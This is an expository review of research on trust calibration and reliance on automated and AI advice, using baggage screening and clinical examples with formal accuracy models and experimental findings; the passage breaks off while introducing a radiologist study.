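# Trusting automated advice: how well people judge a system's expertise against their own, and what misjudgement does to teams

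## What it means to trust an automated adviser the right amount

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust an automated system and what it can do. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1980s, at first with pilots and industrial plant operators, and more recently with people who take advice from machine-learning systems. The practical problem has stayed much the same. The system and the person it advises can each be wrong, and somebody has to decide which to believe.

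At an airport, for example, a security screener examines an X-ray image of a cabin bag while software draws red frames around areas that might contain explosive material. *Single-View, Multi-View and 3D Imaging for Baggage Screening* (Merks and Schwaninger, 2019) reproduces such images. Suppose the software frames something the screener thinks is a harmless block of cheese. Whether to open the bag depends on how good the screener is at reading X-ray images, how good the software is at finding explosives, and which of them is right about this bag.

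Expertise recognition means judging correctly who is better at a task, oneself or the system, both overall and for a given type of case. Baggage-scanning software may find more explosives than a human screener over a year and still misjudge dense food such as cheese, and a screener who has opened a hundred such bags may know that. The screener may also be an excellent judge of knives but have almost no experience of real bombs, in which case a strong feeling that a bag is safe is weak evidence.

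### The basic terms

An aid is any automated system that gives advice, from a simple alarm to a language model. The decision maker is the person who receives the advice and makes the final choice.

A generally accepted definition of trust, from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following an automated aid's advice or handing it the task, whatever the person's attitude. Self-confidence is the person's expectation of doing the task well without help.

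Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe single decisions, so one case of either does not prove that the decision maker's policy is bad. Suppose an aid is right 95 times in 100, and a decision maker is right 80 times in 100 and cannot spot the aid's errors. The best policy is to follow the aid every time, even though this produces five cases of over-reliance in 100 decisions. Lee and See also accept that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be incorrect.

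Usage varies between authors. Studies of alarms often use "compliance" to mean that an operator acts on an alarm, as Huegli (2021) does in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, and "reliance" to mean that the operator does nothing while the alarm is silent. Some authors call the two together "dependence".

### Why trust and reliance come apart

A screener may distrust the software and rely on it anyway. With a long queue and a few seconds for each bag, the screener has no time to search the image again and accepts the software's result. Rules can also force a screener to rely on the software. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested two arrangements with professional screeners. In one, the software raised an alarm on the screen and the screener resolved it; in the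 other, the software made the decision. Reliance in the second arrangement is complete, whatever the screener thinks of the software. Hättenschwiler and colleagues concluded that wide use of such software would increase the detection of explosives, and that letting it decide instead of the screener should be considered.

People can also trust an aid without using it. Lee and See describe operators who trust a controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

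People's reported trust in automation is only weakly related to how much they use or follow it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between the two and found a weighted mean of r = .15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from an experiment with six operators. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

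Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators a simulated flight task with four subtasks, each of which they could hand to automation that was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation, though they accepted its prompts more often when their workload was higher. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but the result fits the larger body of correlations. On this evidence, reliance is a poor measure of trust, though researchers have often used it as one.

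### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three properties of well-placed trust. One is calibration, which is how closely trust matches the aid's capability. On a graph of trust against capability, well-calibrated trust lies along the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and distrust lies below it.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A screener might work with three aids that are right in 60, 75 and 95 percent of cases, but expect them to be right in 75, 77 and 78 percent. These expectations are correct on average, but they span only 3 points while the aids' capability spans 35, so the screener will rely too much on the worst aid and too little on the best.

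Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person's trust differs between the parts or functions of a system. The baggage software searches for explosive material, so a screener with this kind of trust would not take a missing frame as a sign that a bag contains no knife. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, whereas a less discerning user goes by the long-run average. People's trust shows at least some specificity. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent controllers.

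These definitions are hard to apply because researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, while an aid's capability is often measured as a percentage of correct answers. A rating of six out of seven has no exact equivalent in percent correct. To report overtrust, researchers therefore need to measure both in the same unit, for example by asking decision makers to estimate how often the aid is right.

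Confidence calibration, a separate property with a confusingly similar name, is the match between the confidence people state in their own judgements and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated screener reports being 80 percent sure about each of a hundred bags, the screener will be right about roughly 80 of them. This measure does not involve the software. A screener could judge the accuracy of their own readings well and badly misjudge the aid's, or the reverse, and choosing sensibly between the two requires judging both well.

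### From plant operators to trust

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the difficulty in industrial plants, where automatic systems handled routine control and a human operator monitored them. Companies installed these systems because they did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that they were working. Bainbridge considered the operator's monitoring task impossible, asking "which of the decisions is to be accepted?" if a computer makes them because human judgement is not adequate.

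The arrangement also erodes the skill that the monitor needs. Manual skills deteriorate without practice, and knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may now be a novice at running it. Operators who judge their ability by memories of running the plant manually will overrate it. To stay in practice, operators at one automated plant Bainbridge knew of switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present.

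Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, credits Bonnie Muir's 1987 paper with the idea of calibrated trust, in which trust corresponds exactly to what a system can do. Muir expected trust in machines to develop as trust between people seemed to, based first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. When Muir and Neville Moray tested this on a simulated pasteurisation plant in 1996, faith came first. Lee and See explain that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had much experience of how it performed.

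The finding is in some doubt. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II*. Jieun Lee and colleagues made that attempt in 2021, and the atlas gives its outcome as "failed". In their study, dependability governed trust throughout.

### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee, who worked with Moray on the same kind of simulated plant, added self-confidence, the operator's view of their own ability. Operators could control parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. People lean towards automatic control when their trust in the controller exceeds their self-confidence, and towards manual control when it is lower. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee fitted a time-series model that combined trust and self-confidence with a personal bias for each operator. It accounted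 for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of three controllers, and held up in a further experiment with different faults.

That range is far from Patton's 2 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Lee followed the same operators over time, included self-confidence, and allowed for each operator's leaning for or against automation, which may explain much of the fit. Patton's average compares different people on trust alone. It includes three slightly negative correlations from a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray with 18 participants. Patton's new experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships, supported the comparison rule, as people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

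The rule describes how people choose, but they can follow it and still choose badly. If the aid is right in 85 percent of cases and the decision maker in 75 percent, a person who estimates the aid's accuracy at 80 percent and their own at 90 percent will work by hand and lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Someone who overestimates both by ten points will still choose the aid, because the two errors cancel. A bad choice here comes from misjudging the difference between the two accuracies.

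In an early experiment, reported in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances impaired manual control. Operators kept to manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Perhaps their self-confidence had not fallen along with their ability, or perhaps they had a reason unrelated to how well they thought each option would perform, such as a sense of responsibility. Counting switches cannot distinguish between these explanations.

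### Misuse, disuse and the move to AI advice

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two errors misuse (over-reliance on automation) and disuse (neglecting or underusing it), and much of the older literature uses these terms. They added "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how this will affect human performance, which can promote both misuse and disuse.

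In their account, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If a detector flags 90 percent of bombs and 5 percent of harmless bags, and one bag in a million contains a bomb, a million bags will produce about 50,000 false alarms and an average of 0.9 true ones. A screener who assumes that an alarm is false will nearly always be right, even though the detector may be far better than the screener at finding bombs. Operators can then start to ignore the alarms, which Huegli describes as a cry-wolf effect.

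Misjudging ability is only one source of such errors. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), operators may also fail to notice that they can choose between automated and manual control. A better estimate of the aid's accuracy would not help those operators.

Research on trust in automation now covers more than plant controllers and alarms. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, reviewed the research again with increasingly capable automation in mind. Work on newer systems still uses the older vocabulary. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* draws on both Lee and See and Parasuraman and Riley in discussing AI agents that support decisions under time pressure. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the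 ironies Bainbridge described remained. A practitioner's essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies them to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person supervises them.

Language models make specificity harder to achieve. A single model may advise on a tax return, a rash and a line of code with different accuracy in each, and users may not be able to tell the difference from how its answers are worded. Its developer may also replace it within months, so a user's experience with the old version is an uncertain guide to the new one.

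### What kinds of evidence exist

Formal models show how much harm a given misjudgement would do under stated assumptions, but not how often people make it. To measure that, experimenters ask people to estimate their own accuracy and the aid's, then compare the estimates with the results. Because people do not always act on their beliefs, other experiments record how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. These can separate discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject it. Studies over many trials show whether experience corrects a mistaken view of the aid, and team experiments show how such a view affects coordination, the way members divide tasks and share information. Surveys and accident investigations cover real work with serious consequences, though investigators mostly see the cases that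 went wrong and cannot rerun them with a different operator. Trials of displays, explanations and training test most directly whether changing what people know about an aid changes what they do with its advice.

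## Formal models: what misjudging expertise costs

A person who takes advice can end up with the right answer in three ways. The person and the aid may agree on it, the person may be right and turn down wrong advice, or the person may be wrong and adopt correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, add up the three probabilities to get the accuracy of the final decisions:

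accuracy = P(both right) + P(person right, aid wrong) × (1 − FAR) + P(person wrong, aid right) × HR

When the aid's answer contradicts people's own, the hit rate (HR) is how often they adopt it if it is correct, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they adopt it if it is wrong. FAR is unrelated to the false alarms of a baggage scanner. The formula assumes that people form their own answer before they see the aid's and keep it if the two agree.

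Suppose a screener trains on 1,000 bags, half of which contain a threat. Working alone, the screener judges 70 percent of them correctly and the software 85 percent, and each is equally accurate on dangerous and harmless bags. Their errors are independent, so the screener is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the software is. Both are then right about 595 bags, only the screener is right about 105, only the software is right about 255, and both are wrong about 45. A screener who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would be correct on 955 bags, or 95.5 percent.

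Nobody chooses that well. Suppose the screener adopts the software's opposing answer 40 percent of the time when it is correct and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. These rates are close to the 34 and 20 percent that Berger and colleagues estimate from ten datasets. The screener then gets 595 + 84 + 102 = 781 bags right, or 78.1 percent. That is eight points better than the screener working alone, but following the software on every bag would have added fifteen.

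### Discrimination and response bias

Weak discrimination or a response bias against taking advice could produce that result. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It assumes that opposing advice varies in how convincing it is, that correct advice is more convincing on average, and that the person adopts any advice that passes a certain cut-off.

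Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average convincingness of correct and of incorrect advice, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off. Berger and colleagues calculate both from the two adoption rates:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the person adopts wrong advice as often as correct advice. A positive c means that the person leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative c means that they lean towards accepting it. For the screener, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 0.59 and c is about 0.55.

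With d′ fixed, the best cut-off depends on who is more often right when the two disagree. If all errors cost the same, it is

best c = ln[P(person right, aid wrong) / P(person wrong, aid right)] / d′

For the screener this is ln(0.105/0.255)/0.59, or about −1.51. The screener should adopt nearly all opposing advice, and would then judge about 85.3 percent of the bags correctly.

Now suppose the screener mistakenly swaps the two accuracies, believing that the software is right 70 percent of the time and the screener 85 percent. The same formula gives a cut-off of +1.51, so the screener rejects nearly all opposing advice and accuracy falls to 72.5 percent.

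| Screener's policy | HR | FAR | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0 | 0 | – | 70.0% |
| Best cut-off for swapped accuracies | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.51 | 72.5% |
| Original adoption rates | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 78.1% |
| No leaning either way | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 81.7% |
| Always follow the software | 1 | 1 | – | 85.0% |
| Best cut-off for true accuracies | 0.96 | 0.89 | −1.51 | 85.3% |
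| Perfect choice | 1 | 0 | – | 95.5% |

The screener loses 12.8 percentage points here by misjudging who is the expert, despite being exactly as good at judging individual pieces of advice as before. That loss is nearly all of the benefit the software could have provided.

A screener who judges the two accuracies correctly, however, scores only 0.3 percentage points higher than the software alone. With so little ability to tell good advice from bad, the screener correctly overrules the software on about 12 bags in 1,000 and wrongly overrules it on about 9. Better discrimination would raise the score, with the best cut-off, to 86.6 percent at a d′ of 1 and 90.6 percent at a d′ of 2. Knowing who is more accurate overall also matters less as discrimination improves. At a d′ of 2, a screener who reversed the two accuracies would still score 87.4 percent.

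### Too much advice, or the wrong advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a similar distinction to divide up the accuracy that people lose. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the aid's answer. They define over-reliance as a higher level than a rational decision maker's, so adopting a single wrong answer from the aid is not in itself over-reliance. They then ask how well someone with the same reliance level could have done by choosing the best cases in which to adopt the aid's answer.

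In the worked example, the screener adopts the software's answer in 123 of 360 disagreements. If the screener had instead picked 123 cases in which the software was right, accuracy would have been 82.3 percent. The screener therefore falls 17.4 points short of perfect choice, 13.2 from adopting advice too rarely and 4.2 from adopting it in the wrong cases.

This division depends on the benchmark. A screener who always chose correctly would adopt the software's answer in 71 percent of disagreements, but a screener with a d′ of 0.59 who uses the best possible cut-off would adopt it in 94 percent. Measured against perfect choice, the second screener over-relies on the software, even though any other cut-off would give worse results.

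Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a US law school admission test with an aid's help. Bansal's team had suspected over-reliance. Guo's team found that people did adopt the aid's answers somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from choosing the wrong answers to adopt. The experimenters had chosen an aid about as accurate as the participants, so there was no large difference in expertise to misjudge.

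Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews in which the aid was right 87 percent of the time and people were barely better than chance. Even a perfectly rational decision maker would have gained little from consulting the people's answers. Berger and colleagues used data from the same study and found that participants were poor at discriminating and took too little advice.

### When a person's judgement adds anything

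If the aid is more accurate than the person, having the person make the final decision is worthwhile only when their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the person to do better than both the aid and their own unaided judgement, provided the person never changes an answer that they and the aid agree on. The screener with the original adoption rates does not meet this condition, with 84 correct overrides and 153 wrong ones.

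Campagner and colleagues checked the condition in seven clinical datasets, some of them with simulated aids. In four, the aid was more accurate than the clinicians, and in each of these the clinicians overruled it wrongly more often than correctly. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, overruled the aid correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77 percent, while the aid alone would have scored 80 percent. In the other three datasets, the clinicians were initially slightly more accurate than the aid, and their final answers were more accurate than both the aid's answers and their own first ones.

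The authors call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong aid discourages people from correcting it. Their knee-scan counts point to a different explanation. The radiologists adopted only 46 of the 284 correct answers that contradicted their own, so they were hardly deferring to the aid. When an aid is better, people have fewer of its errors to correct and more good advice to reject, so the habit of mostly keeping their own answers does more harm.

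### The value of advice and the penalty for misusing it

The accuracy formula takes people's adoption rates as given. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start instead from the information that the person and the aid each have. In this framework, published in February 2026, the effect of receiving advice is a difference between two quantities:

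improvement over the person alone = value of what the aid adds − penalty for misusing it

The value is how much the aid's signal would improve the decisions of someone who had the person's knowledge and used the signal perfectly. It can never be negative, because a perfect user could ignore the signal. The penalty is the expected distance between the ideal decision and the one the person makes. When the penalty is larger than the value, advice makes the person's decisions worse, even if the aid is informative.

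Amin and colleagues prove this for measures that depend on how far off a decision is, such as squared error, but not for simple counts of right and wrong. A rough equivalent is still useful for the worked example. The software's advice can raise a screener with a d′ of 0.59 from 70 to 85.3 percent, a gain of 15.3 points. Of that gain, 7.2 points are lost with the original adoption rates and 12.8 with the reversed accuracies.

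An aid's value depends on what the person using it already knows, so its accuracy alone is a poor guide. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an aid each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If either one gives a positive result, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5 percent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the two use different evidence and both results are positive, the chance rises to 83.1 percent. The aid would therefore be very useful to this doctor, even though it would be nearly useless alone. An aid that only summarised an X-ray the doctor had already read might be accurate but add almost nothing.

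### Shared errors

The worked example overstates what the screener adds because it assumes that the screener and the software make errors independently. If the screener had also missed everything the software missed, choosing perfectly between them would have given 85 percent, the same as the software alone.

Human and machine errors overlap in practice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan unsafe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5 percent and a language model on 65.3 percent. Perfect choice between the two answers would have been right on 78.0 percent, compared with about 87 percent if the errors had been independent. The correlation between human and model errors was about 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means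 identical errors. The same correlation in the worked example would lower the ceiling from 95.5 to 88.8 percent. At a d′ of 0.59, the screener's best policy would then be to follow the software almost every time.

Showing people advice may make their errors overlap more with the aid's. When Shi and colleagues' raters worked without help, their committees were right on 36.7 percent of the questions that the model got wrong. When the raters chose from up to three answers suggested by the model, the figure fell to 20.6 percent. The comparison was not controlled, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. If advice does have this effect, the accuracy formula should be used with care when people see the aid's answer first, because it starts from an independent judgement that they may never have formed.

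### Correlation neglect

Overlap also makes agreement easier to misread. A doctor and an aid may agree about an X-ray because both misread the same shadow. A doctor who treats the aid's answer as independent confirmation counts one piece of evidence twice and becomes too sure of the diagnosis. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

To work out the harm done by correlation neglect, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of small clues about an unknown quantity. The person sees some of the clues and the aid sees others. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the aid's clues that the person already has. A person with correlation neglect knows how reliable each source is but always combines them as if λ were zero.

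Suppose that in the model, a person working alone has an expected squared error of 0.50, and an aid's evidence is half as precise as the person's. If they share no clues, the aid's advice lowers the error to 0.40. If the person already has 90 percent of the aid's clues, the aid is just as accurate, but a person who allows for the overlap can lower the error only to 0.498, and a person who neglects it raises the error to 0.544.

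In this model, advice always helps a person with correlation neglect when λ is below one half, because the aid then brings more new clues than old ones. Above one half, advice helps only if the aid is strong enough. Above a higher threshold, which is 0.75 for the person in the numerical case, the advised person never does better than both the person alone and the aid alone.

Amin and colleagues also find that once aids are good enough, the aid alone outperforms the person it advises. This holds only if people never learn to correct for the overlap. A person who used the advice perfectly would always add something, as long as they had any information the aid lacked.

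Nobody has yet measured λ across real domains, so it is hard to say which of these cases is common. Correlation neglect also cannot explain every misjudgement, because it leads people to give an aid's advice too much weight, while the screener in the worked example, like many people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, gives it too little. Amin and colleagues say their model could be extended to include overconfidence and aversion to algorithms.

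### Advice of unknown quality

All of these calculations depend on how good the aid is, which its users often don't know. They can easily compare its answers with their own, but they have to wait for outcomes to learn which were right. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can be certain of benefiting from a forecast.

Their answer depends on the direction of the errors. If the aid's forecasts tend to be too low when the person's are too high, and are at least somewhat related to the truth, a cautious rule is guaranteed to help. The person moves their own estimate slightly towards whatever part of the aid's forecast they could not have predicted from that estimate.

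If the errors run in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the strongest link between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the weakest link between the aid's forecasts and the truth. The more the errors overlap, the better the aid must be, or the worse the person. An expert whose forecasts contain little noise can therefore use very little of the advice safely, even if it contains something new. Someone who knew the aid's true quality could benefit from any new information in it.

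Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two language models from 2025. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. The first figure may be partly due to events nobody could have foreseen, which would push both forecasts off in the same direction. Byun and Wilder also tried several prompts meant to make the models think differently from people. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative, and the benefit was small.

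### When delegation works

Sometimes a person must decide whether to delegate a task before seeing the aid's answer. The accuracy formula doesn't apply here, because the person can't react to a disagreement. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues set out three conditions under which delegation beats the better of person and aid working alone, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. The two must have complementary skills, meaning each can do some tasks the other cannot. Whoever delegates must recognise which tasks those are and act on that knowledge.

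They argue that recognition depends mostly on metaknowledge, the ability to judge what one knows. Someone who is sure of an answer should give it, and someone who has no idea loses nothing by passing the task on, however good or bad the aid is. People can follow this rule without fully comparing their expertise with the aid's, but it fails when they are sure of wrong answers.

The screener from the worked example shows how much metaknowledge can matter. Suppose the screener gets 90 percent of easy bags right and 40 percent of hard ones. If 60 percent of the bags are easy, the average is still 70 percent. Suppose also that the software is right 85 percent of the time on both kinds. A screener who keeps the easy bags and delegates the hard ones will reach 88 percent, which is more than the best cut-off achieved with a d′ of 0.59. One who delegates the same number of bags at random will reach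 76 percent and would do better to delegate everything.

Fügener and colleagues tested delegation in both directions between people and an automated aid, using 100 images and 449 people recruited online. People alone classified 71.7 percent of the images correctly, and the aid alone classified 77 percent correctly. When people could delegate to the aid, they reached 74 percent, still below the aid alone. When the aid delegated to people every image on which its confidence was below average human accuracy, the combination reached 87 percent.

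Choosing perfectly between the people and the aid would have given 89.9 percent, so the two had complementary skills, which the people failed to use. The aid succeeded because its confidence scores predicted its errors well.

Software is not always good at this either. Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups of a program that chose between the human and model answers they had collected. Even with the best-performing rule for each set-up, the program did on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source. Safety questions may be harder to sort than pictures of animals and household objects, and the models' confidence only moderately predicted whether they were right.

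Berger and colleagues propose another arrangement, which avoids the problem of recognition. A person and an aid answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In the worked example, accuracy is 84.7 percent if the second screener is also 70 percent accurate and makes independent errors. That is much better than the original screener's 78.1 percent but slightly worse than the software alone, and a second screener has to check 36 percent of the bags.

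### When accuracy varies

The formula uses one accuracy for the person and one for the aid, which hides weaknesses such as the software's trouble with dense food. Suppose the software is right about 95 percent of ordinary bags but only 45 percent of bags full of food, and a fifth of the bags are full of food. Its average accuracy is 85 percent. A screener who is 70 percent accurate on both kinds of bag can reach 90 percent by following the software on ordinary bags and ignoring it on the rest. The screener needs to know about the software's weakness to do this, but doesn't need any skill at judging individual pieces of advice.

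Accuracy that changes over time has the opposite effect, because a policy that was once right becomes outdated. If an update lowered the software's accuracy from 85 to 60 percent and the screener kept the old cut-off of −1.51, the final decisions would be right only 62.5 percent of the time, and the screener would do better alone. Models of learning from outcomes cover how quickly people notice such a change.

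### When errors have different costs

So far every error has counted the same, but the best cut-off changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. In the worked example, if adopting wrong advice did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the screener should lean towards rejecting the software's answers, even though the software would still be more accurate than the screener. Reluctance to follow the better adviser therefore doesn't always mean that someone has misjudged its expertise.

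In practice, some kinds of mistake are usually worse than others. Missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag, so a screener should take the software's warnings seriously but be slow to accept a "safe" rating for a bag that looks suspicious. A single value of c cannot describe that policy.

Campagner and colleagues describe a simple version of it, in which a warning from either the person or the aid is enough. Under this rule, the screener and the software would catch 95.5 percent of the threats in the training set, compared with 85 percent for the software alone. They would also stop 40.5 percent of the harmless bags, and their overall accuracy would fall to 77.5 percent. This may still be the better rule for finding bombs, but an airport might soon abandon it if staff had to search two in every five harmless bags.

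### The case for overconfident advice

Designers usually try to make an aid's stated confidence match its accuracy. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that matching the two is best only if people use the information well. If people give advice too little weight, an aid that exaggerates its confidence may lead them to better decisions.

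The researchers first collected answers from 246 people on four tasks, including dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. Participants answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answers. The advice, a stand-in for an AI model, was an average of other people's answers and was right about 80 percent of the time. The researchers used these data to build a statistical model of how people respond to advice, then used the model to find the confidence levels that would produce the best final decisions. The resulting advice gave the same answers with higher stated confidence.

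New participants in the United States improved more with the exaggerated advice on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy was higher with exaggerated advice than with honest advice, by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for identifying cities.

The worked example suggests why exaggerating an aid's confidence can help. An aid that sounds more certain will be more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, so exaggeration mainly changes c. If it moved the screener's c from 0.55 to zero and left d′ unchanged, accuracy would rise from 78.1 to 81.7 percent. With software that was right only 60 percent of the time, the same change would lower accuracy from 71.6 to 70.3 percent. By the same reasoning, an aid should understate its confidence to people who give advice too much weight.

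Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that such advice can mislead its users, and say that the method is not ready for practical use. They tested it on ordinary people, not experts, and the advice was usually better than the participants' own judgement. They also did not follow anyone for long enough to see what happens when users find out that advice shown with 95 percent confidence is right much less often than that.

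## Experiments on beliefs: how accurately people rate themselves and the aid

A screener who mixes up their own accuracy and the software's, as in the worked example, loses most of the software's benefit. People in experiments usually make a milder mistake. Most overrate their own accuracy, but some also overrate the aid's and so still rank the two correctly.

### Knowing how good one is

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 160 photographs of faces to 732 people recruited online. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were aged 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. Participants had the best chance of a bonus if they reported their honest beliefs.

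The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an aid's estimate for half of the faces. The other 239 worked alone. The aid was more accurate than about 94 percent of people working alone. Participants who had the aid learned that it did better than the average person but worse than the best, and that its stated probabilities were well calibrated. Because these participants largely knew how good the aid was, the experiment mainly tests whether people know how good they are themselves.

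A participant who gives a probability above 50 percent has in effect answered "over 21", and one who gives a lower probability has answered "under 21". Confidence is the probability of the chosen answer, so someone who sees a 20 percent chance that a person is over 21 is 80 percent confident in "under". The researchers then define three quantities:

ability = share of answers that are correct (a probability of exactly 50 percent counts as half correct)

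net confidence = average confidence − ability

calibration = −|net confidence|

Someone who is 80 percent confident on average but right only 65 percent of the time has a net confidence of +15 points and a calibration of −15. Someone who is 60 percent confident and right 75 percent of the time also has a calibration of −15. The best calibration is zero. Because the measure uses averages, a person who is overconfident about half of the faces and equally underconfident about the rest would also score zero. However, the main findings held with a different measure of calibration.

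Without the aid, 79.5 percent of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. The aid raised accuracy from 65.5 to 72.4 percent, but 68 percent of the people who had it would have done better by copying its answers.

To find out who gained most, the researchers measured each person's ability and calibration on 80 faces without the aid, then measured accuracy on the other 80. They fitted this equation:

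accuracy = α₀ + α₁ × ability + α₂ × calibration + T × (β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × calibration) + error

T is 1 for people with the aid and 0 for people without it, so β₁ and β₂ show how the benefit of the aid varies with ability and calibration, both measured in standard deviations. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an estimated 1.35 points more from the aid (β₂), about 20 percent of the average benefit. The estimate of β₁ was −2.16, so more able people gained less.

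By this equation, a person one standard deviation below average in ability and one above average in calibration gains 9.7 points from the aid, while a person with the opposite traits gains 2.7 points. More confident participants did relatively badly on faces that the aid judged correctly, and less confident participants did relatively badly on faces that it judged wrongly. One would expect this if confidence mainly shifts the cut-off for accepting advice.

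Caplin and colleagues randomised access to the aid but could not randomise calibration, so a related trait could explain the calibration result. For example, well-calibrated people may also be more attentive, and attention could help them use advice. Intelligence does not seem to be the explanation, because controlling for scores on a short reasoning test left the result almost unchanged.

Measurement error could also distort the results, since a calibration score might pick up some of the ability that 80 faces fail to capture. But calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never had the aid, and correcting for measurement error gave a larger, though less precise, effect. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, reaches the same conclusions.

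### What better calibration might do for inequality

Less able participants also tended to be less well calibrated, so many of the people with the most to gain from the aid used it poorly. To estimate how much this matters, Caplin and colleagues calculated what would happen if everybody were perfectly calibrated. They measured inequality by the interquartile range, which here is the gap in accuracy between someone who does better than three quarters of participants and one who does better than only a quarter.

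| Calibration | Gap without the aid | Gap with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect for everyone | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

With the aid, the gap is 34 percent smaller than it was originally if people have their actual calibration, and 61 percent smaller if their calibration is perfect. Without the aid, calibration makes almost no difference.

The figures come from the fitted equation, not from an experiment in which people became better calibrated. They depend on the assumptions that the equation's straight line continues all the way to perfect calibration and that a person who learned to be calibrated would use the aid as well as someone who already was.

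Some of the link between low ability and poor calibration may also come from measurement error. On 80 faces, chance typically moves a person's score by about five points in either direction. An unlucky run both lowers measured ability and raises measured overconfidence.

### The same test with radiologists

Judging ages from photographs requires no training, and experts might know their own limits better. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also coauthored the face study, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists. The data came from an earlier experiment in which they read chest X-rays with and without an aid. The radiologists gave probabilities for up to 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture, and Martin counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the average judgement of five expert radiologists.

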